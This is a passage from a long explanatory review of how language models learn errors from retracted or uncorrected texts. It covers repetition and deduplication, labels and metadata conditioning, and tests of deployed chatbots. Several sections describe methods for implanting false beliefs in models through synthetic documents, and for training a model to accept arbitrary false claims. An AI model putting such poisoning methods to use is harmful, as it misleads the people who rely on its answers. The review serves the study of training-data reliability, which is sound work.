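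In 57 per cent of the 295 answers, the models gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. In one answer, a model said it did not know. When a model gave one of the two versions, it was the erroneous one 45 per cent of the time, with no clear difference between small and large models. The rate was 53 per cent for errors of scope and 32 per cent for other errors. On three questions, all five models gave the erroneous version. In answer to one of these, about plastics in contact with food, they said that a certain test was not mandatory, which matches the original text, but the corrected text requires the test.

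Such agreement suggests that the models had learned the wording, but the overall rate is hard to interpret. Models that had seen neither text and guessed between the two would be wrong about half the time, which is within Gracia's range of uncertainty of 31 to 60 per cent. There were no comparison questions about passages that never needed correcting, so it is unclear how often the same models get ordinary legal details wrong.

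In the second test, the models saw both passages, and each pair appeared in both orders. Without labels, the models were right 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, and this did not change when Gracia added the name of the act. The models mostly chose by position. The four larger models picked the second passage in 82 to 95 per cent of cases, and they chose the same passage in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. A model that always picks the second passage scores exactly 50 per cent, because it is right in one order and wrong in the other. The near-chance result therefore doesn't show whether the models had learned both versions, one or neither.

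Once each passage had a date and a label, the four larger models chose the corrected passage 99 to 100 per cent of the time, almost regardless of its position. The smallest model chose it only 65 per cent of the time, although the prompt had already stated that one version came from a corrigendum.

It is harder for a label to help during training than in a prompt. The original act would appear in one document and the corrigendum perhaps in another, among trillions of tokens, and the model would later have to produce the right figure with neither text in its prompt. Gracia's test is good evidence for including a document's status in the prompt when a system retrieves that document, but none of the models in the test was trained on labelled text.

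Nor did Gracia find that the uncorrected dataset had caused the wrong answers. Mistral, Meta and Alibaba have not published their models' training data, so Gracia used the older legal model described earlier, whose data included EurlexResources. It did not prefer the errors more often than the general model it was built from. To score a passage, the test hides each word in turn and adds up

log p(wₜ | all the other words),

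where wₜ is the hidden word. The passage with the higher total is the one the model prefers. When Gracia divided each total by the number of tokens, the legal model preferred the errors 4.1 percentage points less often than the general one, the opposite of the prediction.

The comparison may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect, because the general model had been trained on web pages, some of which may have contained the same uncorrected laws.

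## How repetition and conflicting versions shape what a model learns

Whether a model learns an uncorrected passage, and whether it also learns the correction, depends largely on how often each version appears in the training data and in how many different wordings.

### Nine copies and one correction

Training lowers the average of −log p over all the tokens in the corpus, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. Each token counts equally, whether it comes from a retracted paper or from the notice that retracts it, and a sentence that appears on nine pages counts nine times. No step in training checks a statement's editorial status. Developers can give a trusted source more weight, as the Pile does by including Wikipedia three times, but they have to choose the source themselves.

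Suppose that a corpus contains ten copies of a law with the words "Employers must keep these records for at least". In nine copies the next word is "one", and in the corrected copy it is "two". If the model gives "one" the probability p and "two" the rest, its average loss at this point is

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

0.9 / p = 0.1 / (1 − p), so p = 0.9.

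With natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.33. It rises to 0.69 if the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, and to 0.47 if it gives "one" 0.99, because the loss on the single corrected copy is then very large. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the corpus. A chatbot that always picks the most probable word would still answer "one" every time.

A correction can make a model less likely to predict an error when both follow the same words, but a retraction notice seldom repeats the paper's sentences with different endings. If nine copies of a paper say that a drug halved the risk of stroke, a separate notice that the journal has retracted the paper doesn't give that sentence another ending, so the best prediction for it stays the same. The notice can affect the model's answers about the drug only if the model connects the two documents.

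Real models' predictions differ from the proportions in the corpus. The models can't store every sentence of a large corpus, and what they learn from one wording affects their predictions for others. Their predictions also depend on the order of the documents and on anything the models learned before training on the conflicting texts.

### Early measurements

The best-known experiments on repetition date from 2021 to 2023 and used models much weaker than today's. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* compared a model trained on C4 with two trained on deduplicated versions of it, each with 1.5 billion parameters. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original C4, 1.9 per cent of the tokens the model wrote were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data. For the models trained on the deduplicated versions,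 the share was between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how such copying depends on the number of repetitions. They chose passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times in the Pile, gave models trained on it the beginning of each passage, and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each doubling of the number of repetitions raised the success rate by about the same amount, and the models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times. A tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised it, from 33 per cent with 50 tokens to 65 per cent with 450 for the largest model. A short question may therefore fail to bring out a text that the model has memorised.

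A model can answer a factual question without reproducing any passage word for word. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compares models' accuracy on quiz questions with the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of the questions with about ten such documents and more than 55 per cent of those with 10,000.

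To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues removed all the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30 per cent of C4, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model had mostly got these wrong too. The document counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

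Frequent associations can also produce wrong answers. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) tested GPT-J, a model trained on the Pile. GPT-J answered that Google owns Bell Labs. The correct owner is Nokia, but Google appeared in the same document as Bell Labs 5,167 times, and Nokia 1,744 times. In 38 per cent of its wrong answers, the model gave a word that occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. Some of these cases would arise by chance, since most wrong words are more common than a rare right answer.

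A co-occurrence count rises whenever two words appear together, whatever the document says about them. A report that a drug does not prevent strokes adds to the same count as a paper claiming that it does. If models rely on such counts, news of a retraction could strengthen the association it is meant to correct, but Kang and Choi did not test this.

### Training on both versions

Newer studies deliberately train models on contradictory statements. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested a case close to the nine-to-one example. They further trained finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false versions of 52 facts, such as the capital of France (Paris or Marseille).

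| Share of false statements in the new training data | Share of false answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of false answers was always lower than the share of false statements, partly because roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. The models had probably also learned the true facts already. A new research finding usually doesn't contradict anything a model has already learned, which should make it easier to learn. But answers about everyday facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones, so earlier learning can't be the whole explanation. Answers also stayed stable for long periods, then suddenly switched to the false version.

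For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch, so the models had no earlier knowledge. Each problem in the main corpus of mathematical exercises appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these proportions would give 50 per cent of the probability to the correct solution and 50 per cent to all possible errors combined.

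In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solutions got 59 per cent when the errors were random and 49 per cent when a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem. In models with 0.4 to 3 billion parameters, tested on new problems, the figures were about 55 to 57 per cent and 49 to 51 per cent respectively. One other consistent rule was an exception. The correct solutions got 56 per cent against it, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

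The usual test compares the correct solution with only one wrong one, and the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution in 87 per cent of these comparisons. This exaggerates the model's preference for correct answers. If it spreads half its probability over a dozen possible errors, each gets very little, so the correct solution can easily beat any one of them.

In a test with four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still got 36 per cent of the probability, though it made up only 20 per cent of the corpus. Nine copies of a text with nine different typing errors would similarly divide the probability among those errors, and the correct version could still be the most probable. Nine mirrors of one faulty copy would all reinforce the same error. In Krestnikov's smallest models, with 3.5 million parameters, consistent false solutions beat the correct ones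 in 72 per cent of comparisons when they made up 60 per cent of the corpus, and in 90 per cent when they made up 80 per cent.

Learning a correction doesn't necessarily make a model replace the error. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models further on invented biographies, in which 1,000 people each had two versions that disagreed on one point, such as their university. They trained a second copy of each model without the contradicting versions. They then measured how certain each copy's provisional prediction was after each layer, or successive stage of processing. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies grew more certain at the same rate until about layer 40. After that, the copy trained on both versions became less certain because competing answers gained probability. The researchers suggest that the model may store the two versions separately.

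Style may influence which version prevails. Pham and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that models favour formal text with few spelling mistakes. Most retracted papers fit that description at least as well as the blog posts and comments that criticise them.

Training order can also matter when each version appears equally often. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, invented 25,000 people, each with 1,000 records from 2000 to 2024, and changed details such as their employers over time. Models trained on dated records in chronological order did well on the latest period and poorly on earlier ones. Models trained on the same records in random order did reasonably well on every year, because they had learned to tell the versions apart by the year in the text.

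In a shuffled corpus, then, being newer doesn't help a correction unless its text contains a date or other distinguishing words. With such words, the law in the nine-to-one example would give the model two contexts to learn instead of one. Without such words, chronological training could still favour the correction, but only if the builders sort texts by revision date instead of crawl date.

### Repeating a claim and relying on it

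Even when a model gives a false answer to a direct question, it may not use that answer elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 96 to 100 per cent of the time.

The researchers then tested the models in a guessing game, where a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards using a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asked whether the capital was among four named cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. Further training on true statements restored the direct answers but did not repair the decisions in the game, so checking direct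 answers is not enough to show that a correction has worked.

In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires that reported more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires. After training on 100 passages with the false claim, models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Models still asserted the arrests when the passages gave the number 24 but kept the misleading wording about arrests. Replacing a figure works well in a corrigendum to a law, but it may not be enough to correct a false account.

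A claim affects a model's related answers more when it appears in many kinds of documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on machine-written documents that all assert a chosen claim. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One model learned the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F, and used that temperature in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Training on a mix of documents, including news articles and textbook pages, affected related answers more than training on paraphrases of one description.

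Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Retracted findings rarely contradict basic knowledge so plainly. A plausible result that reviews, news reports and textbooks have described in different words closely resembles the claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted most successfully.

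### How deduplication changes the balance

Deduplication reduces the advantage an error gets from exact copies, but it also reduces the advantage a correction gets from them. The table assumes that a model reproduces the proportions in its corpus and that deduplication removes only identical pages. "Different" pages share the disputed sentence but little else.

| Pages with the error | Pages with the correction | Probability of the error before deduplication | Afterwards |
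|---|---|---|---|
| 9 identical | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 identical | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 9 different | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 9 identical | 9 different | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the software also merges near-duplicates such as a law and its corrected version, the probability of the error becomes either 1 or 0.

The second row of the table could well describe news of a retraction, which often reaches the public as an agency story that many sites reprint. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* identified nearly 14 per cent of the articles in RealNews, a corpus of news pages, as near-duplicates, compared with 3 per cent of the pages in C4. Many of the near-duplicates in RealNews were the same article on several news sites. Papers that rely on a retracted result normally describe it in their own words, so deduplication leaves them in. When a retraction is reported through reprinted stories,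 deduplication could therefore remove more repetitions of the correction than of the error.

Software that deletes repeated passages inside documents could remove attributions as well as standard retraction banners. The same researchers warned that it could delete an attribution but leave the content it belongs to, though they did not measure the effect.

### Findings too rare to learn

Many retracted findings may appear too rarely for a model to learn them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. When the biographies were 20 per cent of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on each about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to improve steadily only when their share exceeded 30 per cent.

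Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. A small model can lower its average loss more by improving its predictions for web text than by storing facts that it seldom needs. They derive a minimum frequency for learning a fact,

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1),

where M is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. In their experiments the exponent, α + 1, was about 1.15. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer. Tests on three families of published models, Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, also showed that larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects.

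In this account, learning depends on how often each fact appears, not on how many facts the corpus contains. In one test with real Wikipedia biographies, the model learned four times as many facts when half of the biographies were discarded and the rest filled the same share of the training text as the full set had.

Many retracted papers attract little attention, as Gracia's citation counts suggest. If such a paper's abstract appears once in a corpus and nobody else discusses the result, a model may learn nothing specific from it. Today's largest models can learn much rarer facts than those in these experiments, but nobody knows how often a particular finding must appear for a model to learn it. The roughly 9,700 unmarked retracted papers in peS2o therefore can't be taken as a count of the false claims that models trained on it have learned.

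Famous retracted papers are at the other extreme, since many articles are often written about their retractions. The risk is probably greatest for findings that many authors have repeated but whose retraction few have mentioned. To identify them, researchers would have to count statements of the finding and reports of its retraction separately in a training corpus, and then question a model trained on it.

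## Whether a label kept in the training text changes what is learned

A model can learn a false claim from documents that say the claim is false. Slocum and colleagues trained models on thousands of machine-written documents asserting an invented claim, then repeated the training with a warning at the top of every document. For plausible claims, the warnings made little or no difference. A model may therefore learn much the same thing from a retracted paper whether or not the word "retracted" stays in the training text. But other experiments show that models can learn to rely more on some sources than on others.

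### Documents with a warning at the top

The short version of the warning said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models "believe something false". The long version also summarised the invented story and identified which parts were untrue. The claims ranged from the plausible, such as a golfer refusing to join a rival league, to the absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of the distance. Slocum and colleagues also tried more conspicuous warnings, put warnings into chats, and told the model to pretend the claim was true. They always removed the warning or instruction before testing the model.

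| Added to the training text | Belief in absurd claims | Belief in more plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Short or long warning on each document | Weaker | Little or no change |
| Warning that the document is a fake from "Makebelievistan" | Weaker | No reduction |
| Warning inside a training chat | Weaker | No change |
| Instruction to pretend, on each document | None | Weaker on one of the tests |
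| Instruction to pretend, in a training chat | None | None |

When the researchers asked whether a document with such a warning was trustworthy, the models detected the warning and correctly identified the document as false. The experiments don't show whether the models did not use this ability during training, or used it and learned the claim anyway.

One possible reason is that a warning doesn't change the tokens the model has to predict after it. If a document gives 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes, the model still has to assign "450" a high probability to predict the text well, even when a warning comes first. A retraction notice above a paper likewise doesn't change the paper's text.

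The instruction to pretend worked better. The researchers suggest this may be because the model stored the claim as part of a role, but they did not test that directly. A journal's retraction notice is closer to the warnings than to the instruction to pretend, since it states that the findings are unreliable.

Slocum and colleagues also varied how credible the documents looked. They attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions in one version, to invented ones in another, and to nobody in particular in a third. The models learned the claims equally well from all three. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the belief on some tests, although it also made the documents more generic. Retracted papers usually keep their technical language.

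### Why finetuning on one claim differs from pretraining

These models were trained on far more text about a single claim than a pretraining corpus normally contains. The 40,000 documents averaged about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens on one subject. The models learned most claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, whereas a little-known retracted paper may appear in a corpus only once.

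Such concentrated training has side effects. The models began to mention the implanted subject when answering questions that had little to do with it, and some could name it when told they had recently been trained on something false. The researchers reduced these effects by mixing in ordinary web pages and by starting each document with a fixed tag that the model was not trained to predict.

The training mixture also differed from a large corpus in what a model could learn about the warning itself. Every document about the claim carried the warning, and the rest of the text was ordinary web pages, so nothing showed that text below such a warning tends to conflict with other text. In a large corpus, the word "retracted" appears with thousands of different papers, some of which other documents contradict or criticise. A model could in principle learn from these cases what the word implies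 and apply that to a paper that nobody else discusses.

It is unclear how much the differences matter. With fewer repetitions, a warning might have more effect, or the model might have too few examples to connect the warning with the claim. The results for plausible claims are still the more relevant ones, because most retracted findings looked plausible enough to pass peer review.

### Learning which sources are reliable

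Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, provided the kind of evidence that the warnings lacked. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions, which stated whom an alias stood for, and on separate questions and answers, which gave facts about that person.

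Each definition began with one of two random strings, one labeling a reliable source and the other an unreliable source. For example, a definition labeled reliable might identify "xyz" as Cleopatra, and the answers elsewhere would describe xyz as a queen. If "abc" was identified as Socrates in a definition labeled unreliable, the answers about abc would not fit Socrates. The strings had no meaning of their own, so the model could learn which source to rely on only by comparing documents.

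In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without questions and answers. This time the definitions from both sources were correct. The model still answered later questions better when the definition had carried the reliable label. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with different random choices.

The effect depended on how well the label predicted agreement with other documents. When each source was right half the time, the label made no difference. When the reliable source was right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable one was wrong 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on the label than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers. This could be a drawback for retraction labels, because a journal may retract a paper with sound results, for plagiarism for instance, and a model that gave little weight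 to retracted papers in general would be less likely to learn those results.

Several other findings limit what the experiment can show about real corpora:

- The effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, and it shrank when the model processed more examples in each training step.
- It largely disappeared when the definition put the famous name before the alias.
- On direct questions about who an alias was, a third label that the model had never seen before worked better than the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this.
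- When they skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as labels, the model learned the "is" statements better on direct questions about identity, but not on questions about the person's life.

The last finding fits the results of Slocum and colleagues. Even when a model can interpret a phrase correctly, the phrase may have little effect on what the model learns from the text beside it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether the model still had access to the label when it answered a question about an alias. They trained a simple classifier to read the label from the model's internal activity. For the usual form of the definitions, the classifier did no better than chance. The label had apparently affected how the model learned the definition without being stored with it. A model trained on retraction labels might likewise become less likely to repeat a finding without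 being able to identify it as retracted.

The method would work with retractions only if a corpus had enough documents that disagree with retracted papers. But none of the late citations in Gracia's confirmed set mentioned the retraction, and most used the paper's results. If later papers mostly agree with the retracted ones, comparing documents would give a model little evidence that "retracted" is a sign of unreliability.

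### Marking text that is worth storing

A label can also affect how much a model remembers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of knowledge the models stored per parameter. One eighth of the training text described people who each appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li called the other seven eighths junk. It described members of a population of 100 million, most of whom appeared at most once.

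The junk reduced the knowledge stored from the useful biographies by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put one special token in front of every useful biography, the loss fell to a factor of two. With 300 repetitions instead of 100, training with the token matched training without junk. The models learned to prioritise the text after the token without any instructions about it, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as "wikipedia.org" could have the same effect in a real corpus.

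But the junk consisted of facts that came up too rarely to be worth learning, not false claims. In a second experiment, the junk repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people many times, and it did no damage to the other knowledge, even though the useful text had no label. A famous retracted finding is more like those 1,000 biographies, because many documents repeat it. The experiment gives no reason to expect that a label would stop a model from learning it.

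### Connecting a label to individual facts

A label at the top of a document applies to all of it, but users generally ask about one fact. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small model could learn to name the training document an answer came from. They trained the model on 100,000 artificial documents, each with an identifier. They then showed it example answers paired with the right identifiers for half of the documents, and tested it on the other half.

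The position of the identifier made a large difference. The model did poorly at naming sources for the second half when the identifier appeared only at the start or only at the end. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly. An identifier at the end also worked reasonably well if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

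Putting identifiers at the start also made the model much less accurate at answering the questions themselves, perhaps because it had learned to recall facts only after an identifier. Publishers put "RETRACTED:" in the same position. Repeating a label after every sentence avoids the problem, but in this experiment it increased the number of training tokens by about 80 per cent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

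Khalifa and colleagues also had to block attention across document boundaries. Training software often packs several documents into one sequence, and in early trials the model linked identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents. A model could similarly link a retraction label to a sound paper packed next to the retracted one.

An identifier does not indicate whether a document can be trusted, and the study did not test whether the model would rely less on some documents than others. But if a model could reliably identify its source, another program could check that source against a list of retractions. The results are still far from that. The model had 1.1 billion parameters, the documents were artificial, and the model had to be trained on each one with its sentences in several different orders.

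### Training with source addresses

Metadata conditioning puts information about a document before its text for most of pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used the page's domain name, in a method they call MeCo. A Wikipedia article began with the line "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by an empty line and the article.

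The model reads the added line but does not have to predict it. If m is the metadata and x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of the document, training lowers the average of

−log p(xₜ | m, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The tokens of m appear only to the right of the bar, so the model is given them as context but is not trained to predict them. Gao and colleagues found in early trials that the model's scores fell slightly when it was also trained to predict them.

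The researchers left the addresses out for the last 10 per cent of training because users rarely put a web address in front of their questions, and a model always trained with addresses does worse without them. On a test of difficult school science questions given without addresses, a model trained with them to the end scored 28.8, compared with 42.7 for a model trained without any.

With the final phase included, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion, so it needed 33 per cent less data. The gain was one point, from 55.7 to 56.7, and Gao and colleagues could run each experiment only once. But they also found improvements at four model sizes and with three different corpora, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

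The addresses also gave users some control over the finished model. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 60.9 when the question followed the address of a trivia site, 54.7 with no address and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Putting Wikipedia's address before the prompt made offensive output less likely.

These results show that a model can connect a short label with the kind of text that follows it. The wording of the label hardly matters. Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes and concluded that the addresses mainly serve to group documents from the same source.

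### Why a source address is not a status label

Pages on Wikipedia differ from posts on 4chan in almost every sentence, so the address helps a model predict the text. A retracted paper reads much like any other paper. In an ideal model, knowing the label can reduce the loss on a labelled document by at most

log₂(1 / q) bits,

where q is the share of documents with that label. Gracia found about one retracted paper for every 3,200 records in peS2o, which gives a limit of 11.6 bits for a whole paper. If a model needs two bits per token on average, a paper of 5,000 tokens costs it 10,000 bits, so the label could save about a tenth of one per cent. Even this small saving might come from the subject. Retractions cluster in fields such as microRNA research, and a model could learn that "retracted" often precedes text about microRNA without learning anything about reliability.

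Corrections are a better case, because the two versions of a text have different words. In the earlier example, nine copies of a law require employers to keep records for one year and one corrected copy requires two. Suppose the nine copies begin with "superseded" and the corrected one with "in force". The model can then predict "one" after the first label and "two" after the second, so its loss at that word falls from 0.33 to zero.

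A user's question usually contains neither label, so the final phase of training matters. If the same ten copies return there without labels, the best prediction again gives "one" a probability of 0.9. If the builders leave the nine superseded copies out of that phase, only "two" appears without a label. Copying MeCo unchanged could therefore undo the labelling, since its last phase removes the metadata from every document. Nobody in these studies tried leaving out only the superseded copies.

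### What later studies add

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of metadata using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With either full web addresses or detailed scores for a page's educational quality, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the performance of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The same quality scores rounded to three levels had no such effect when placed in front of the text.

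The researchers conclude that metadata has to be finely graded to speed up training. A status label with values such as "corrected" or "retracted" would be coarse. Their results don't fit the rule perfectly, because a scheme with 576 combinations of topic and format did not help either, while the detailed quality scores that did help had only about 26 values. The differences were also small, with average scores between 46.6 and 47.7. A label that does not speed up training could still change what the model learns about the labelled documents, but these tests did not measure that.

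Two details of the set-up would suit a status label. When the software cut a long document into pieces, it repeated the metadata in front of each one, so no piece lost its label. It also left the metadata out 10 per cent of the time. However, combining addresses with quality scores gave no lasting benefit over using just one of them, so it is uncertain whether a model would use a status label placed next to an address.

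Putting the rounded quality scores at the end of the text did help slightly. The model then had to predict the score from the preceding text, which may have led it to track quality throughout the document. This placement would be less promising for retractions, because a model often can't predict from a paper's text that a journal later retracted it.

Metadata can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial languages. Each text followed one of 32 grammars, each defined by five yes-or-no choices. The metadata revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices, and half of the training texts had no metadata. The models then had to complete a text grammatically without metadata.

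| Tokens in the prompt | No choices revealed in training | One | Three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 80% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 86% | 82% |

Models trained with metadata that gave most of the grammar's choices did not learn to infer the grammar from a few tokens. With longer prompts, they caught up or did slightly better. Many questions to chatbots are short, and a question about a drug seldom contains a clue that the research behind it was retracted. But a status label reveals only one property, like the metadata that gave one choice, which caused no clear harm on short prompts. The artificial texts also contained no facts that could be right or wrong.

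*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large released model whose training examples each began with a line giving the content type, language, domain and source. Early in training, the model had to predict this line as well as the text. The developers later excluded the line from the loss, assuming that the model had learned how to use it. They don't list editorial status among the fields, but it could be added in the same format.

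The strongest recent sign that models can learn a general rule from labels comes from Sutradhar and Roger's *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026). They wanted a single model that would accept any claim placed in a special field of its instructions, so they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on documents about thousands of false claims. Before each document, the field stated the claim that the document was about. As in MeCo, the model did not have to predict the field.

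They then filled the field with claims that had not appeared in training. The original model acted on such a claim without mentioning its source in 9 per cent of its answers to simple questions. The figure rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. Part of the increase is a change in whether the model named its source, because the original model often went along with a claim but said it came from the field. Training on a variety of claims still seems to matter, and the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, which attached a warning to one claim, lacked that variety.

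Sutradhar and Roger were training the model to accept claims, the opposite of what a retraction label should do. They included some true claims in the training so that the field would not become a sign that the following text was false. It is unknown whether the field would have become one without this precaution. The field was also present during the tests, whereas a retraction label would have to affect answers to questions that don't include the label.

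### An experiment that would test status labels

Researchers could test this directly by training several models from scratch on corpora that differ only in their labels. The papers whose labels vary should report invented findings, so that no model can learn about them from elsewhere. Five versions of the corpus would distinguish between the main explanations.

| Version of the corpus | Purpose |
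|---|---|
| Retracted papers without any label | Shows what a model learns when the marker is lost |
| "Retracted" once, at the top of the paper | Tests a marker that survives extraction |
| The same label before every piece of the paper, outside the loss | Tests metadata conditioning |
| The same number of labels on randomly chosen papers | Shows whether the label has to be correct to have an effect |
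| No retracted papers | Shows how often models give the finding by guessing |

The researchers would also have to vary whether other documents in the corpus contradict the labelled papers. They should include such documents for some of the papers, so that the model can learn what the label implies. For the rest, the label should be the only sign that the finding is unreliable. If models treat the findings in this second group as doubtful too, they have learned a rule that they can apply to obscure papers. Another version of the experiment would leave the labelled papers out of the final phase of training.

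The questions should contain no labels. Some would ask for the finding directly, and others would require the model to use it, for instance in recommending a treatment. Separate questions would ask whether the paper had been retracted, since a model may treat a finding as doubtful without being able to identify the paper as retracted. Questions about sound papers in the same field would show whether training had made the model treat their findings as doubtful too.

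The test would need a fairly large number of findings. Suppose that a model repeats 50 per cent of the unlabelled findings and that a label reduces this to 40 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 384

findings in each group, if each finding counts once. They would also have to train each version more than once, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. Three runs of each version would mean training 15 models, before any variation in the final phase.

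## What deployed models say about retracted papers and invented findings

Researchers have questioned finished models and chatbots about real retracted papers, and one team invented a disease to see whether chatbots would describe it as real. These tests show how often a system passes on a discredited finding without a warning. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because several different failures lead to the same answer:

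- The training data had no retraction notice, or it had one and the model didn't learn it.
- The journal retracted the paper after the model's training data ended.
- The model had learned of the retraction, but the question didn't bring it out.
- The system searched the web and found a copy without a notice.

A test can rule out some of these. A model without web access cannot have retrieved an unmarked copy, and retraction dates show which notices came too late for training. But none of the tests below searched the training data, so none can establish that a notice was missing from it.

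### Quality ratings for discredited papers

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in September 2024 for *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* From 56,705 papers that databases listed as retracted or questionable, they chose the 217 with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Notices about famous papers should be the easiest for a model to learn. About two thirds of the 217 had simply been retracted. Journals had corrected, replaced or expressed concern about most of the others, and 11 had drawn criticism only from outside the journal.

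The researchers gave the model each paper's title and abstract, together with the guidelines of Britain's national research assessment, and asked it 30 times per paper for a quality rating from 1* to 4* ("world leading"). None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. A few mentioned errors, but not the ones that had caused concern about the papers. The average rating was at least 3* for 73 per cent of the papers, and 190 papers got relatively high ratings, from about 2.5* upwards.

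The other 27 papers scored noticeably lower, possibly because of their bad reputation. However, the model's reports gave other reasons, such as a weak method or a lack of originality, and called the topic controversial in five cases. The best-known papers also did not score lower than the rest, though they might have if the model had learned from the news about them. The correlation between a paper's rating and its rank by online attention was only −0.06.

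Two papers got into the test by mistake with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. Their average ratings were 1.01* and 1.13*, close to the minimum. The model apparently reacts to a retraction notice in its prompt, although it might have given low ratings because there was no study to assess.

Late retractions explain little of this result. The model's training data ended on 1 October 2023, and only eight of the 217 papers drew their first serious criticism after that. The researchers used the model through OpenAI's programming interface without a search tool, so web search was not the cause either. The remaining explanations are that the model never learned of a notice, or that it had learned of it but left it out when asked about quality. Thelwall and colleagues doubt that the model lacked the notices, because they are on the public web. Gracia's search of peS2o shows that a public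 notice can easily be missing from a corpus, but for papers this famous, at least some press reports probably reached the training data.

### Claims taken from retracted papers

The same researchers extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. They left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, where the finding may well be sound.

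| Model's answer | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True, or probably true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research, or partly true | 22.5% |
| Controversial or uncertain | 11.0% |
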